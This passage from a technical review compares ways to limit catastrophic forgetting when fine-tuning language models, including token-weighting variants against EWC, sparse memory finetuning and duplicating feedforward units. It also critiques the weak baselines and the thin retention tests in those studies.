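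Scholz and colleagues compared EWC with two changes to the training signal that need less compute. One ignored the quarter of tokens in each translation that the original model found least likely, and scored below standard fine-tuning on both translation and general ability. The other gave more weight to tokens on which the model was uncertain. It kept 2 points more general ability than standard fine-tuning, but 7.3 points less than EWC. Both methods used translations written in advance, so these results aren't evidence against on-policy training. They do suggest that avoiding surprising words provides little of the benefit.

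### Putting new knowledge in separate weights

The remaining alternatives change where in the network the model learns. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* uses a language model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of a million slots replaces part of one layer. The model performs four lookups per token, each reading only a few dozen slots. Fine-tuning changes only the slots that the model reads often when processing the new text but rarely when processing general text.

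The method scores each slot by multiplying its share of the reads in the current batch by

$$\log\frac{|B|+1}{n+1}$$

where $|B|$ is the number of batches of general text in a reference sample and $n$ is the number of those batches that read the slot. With 1,000 reference batches, a slot that all of them read scores zero, however much the new text uses it. A slot with 0.5% of the current reads that appears in only nine reference batches scores $0.005\times\log(1001/10)=0.023$. The method trains the highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else frozen. This is close in spirit to EWC, with a strict choice between training and freezing in place of a gradual penalty.

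The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory. Sparse memory had the best trade-off curve. The best runs used different optimisers, but sparse memory also forgot less when every method used the same one. Taking general use into account when choosing slots mattered, since training every slot that the new text used still caused catastrophic forgetting.

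However, learning isolated facts one at a time is an unusually severe test, and the baselines included only full fine-tuning and LoRA, not EWC or replay. The method also can't be applied directly to an ordinary downloaded model, because the memory has to be there from pre-training.

Adding capacity to an existing model avoids that problem. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026) copies the hidden units in a network's feedforward layers and halves the outgoing weights of both the originals and the copies, so the enlarged model initially produces the same outputs as the original. For example, a unit with a value of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 contributes 12. After copying, two units with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 6 each. Fine-tuning then changes only the copies.

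On Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights, Adila and colleagues matched standard fine-tuning on new tasks such as translation and science questions, with almost no loss on WinoGrande. For mathematics, they also had to train some of the original weights, and forgetting then increased slightly as they enlarged more layers. When they added new parts that started at zero instead of as copies of existing ones, the model forgot badly even with every original weight frozen, because the new parts still affected its answers to old questions.

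The evidence is too thin to support the claim that the trade-off was eliminated. WinoGrande was the only test of retention. Each question has two choices, so guessing should score about 50%, yet the standard models fell almost to zero after training on translation or on judging whether one statement follows from another. They must have stopped answering in the required form, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. This is a failure, but it does not show that the models had lost the underlying ability.

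The baseline was probably weak as well. Adila and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every method, a thousand times the rate Scholz and colleagues used to fully fine-tune a model of similar size. A lower rate might have prevented much of the collapse. Adila and colleagues also did not compare their method with EWC, replay or LoRA. Extra capacity should be most valuable in small, heavily trained models, because *Forgetting in Language Models* found that these could not learn more without losing something old. But enlarging every layer adds about 60% more weights, so the model needs more memory and compute every time it runs.
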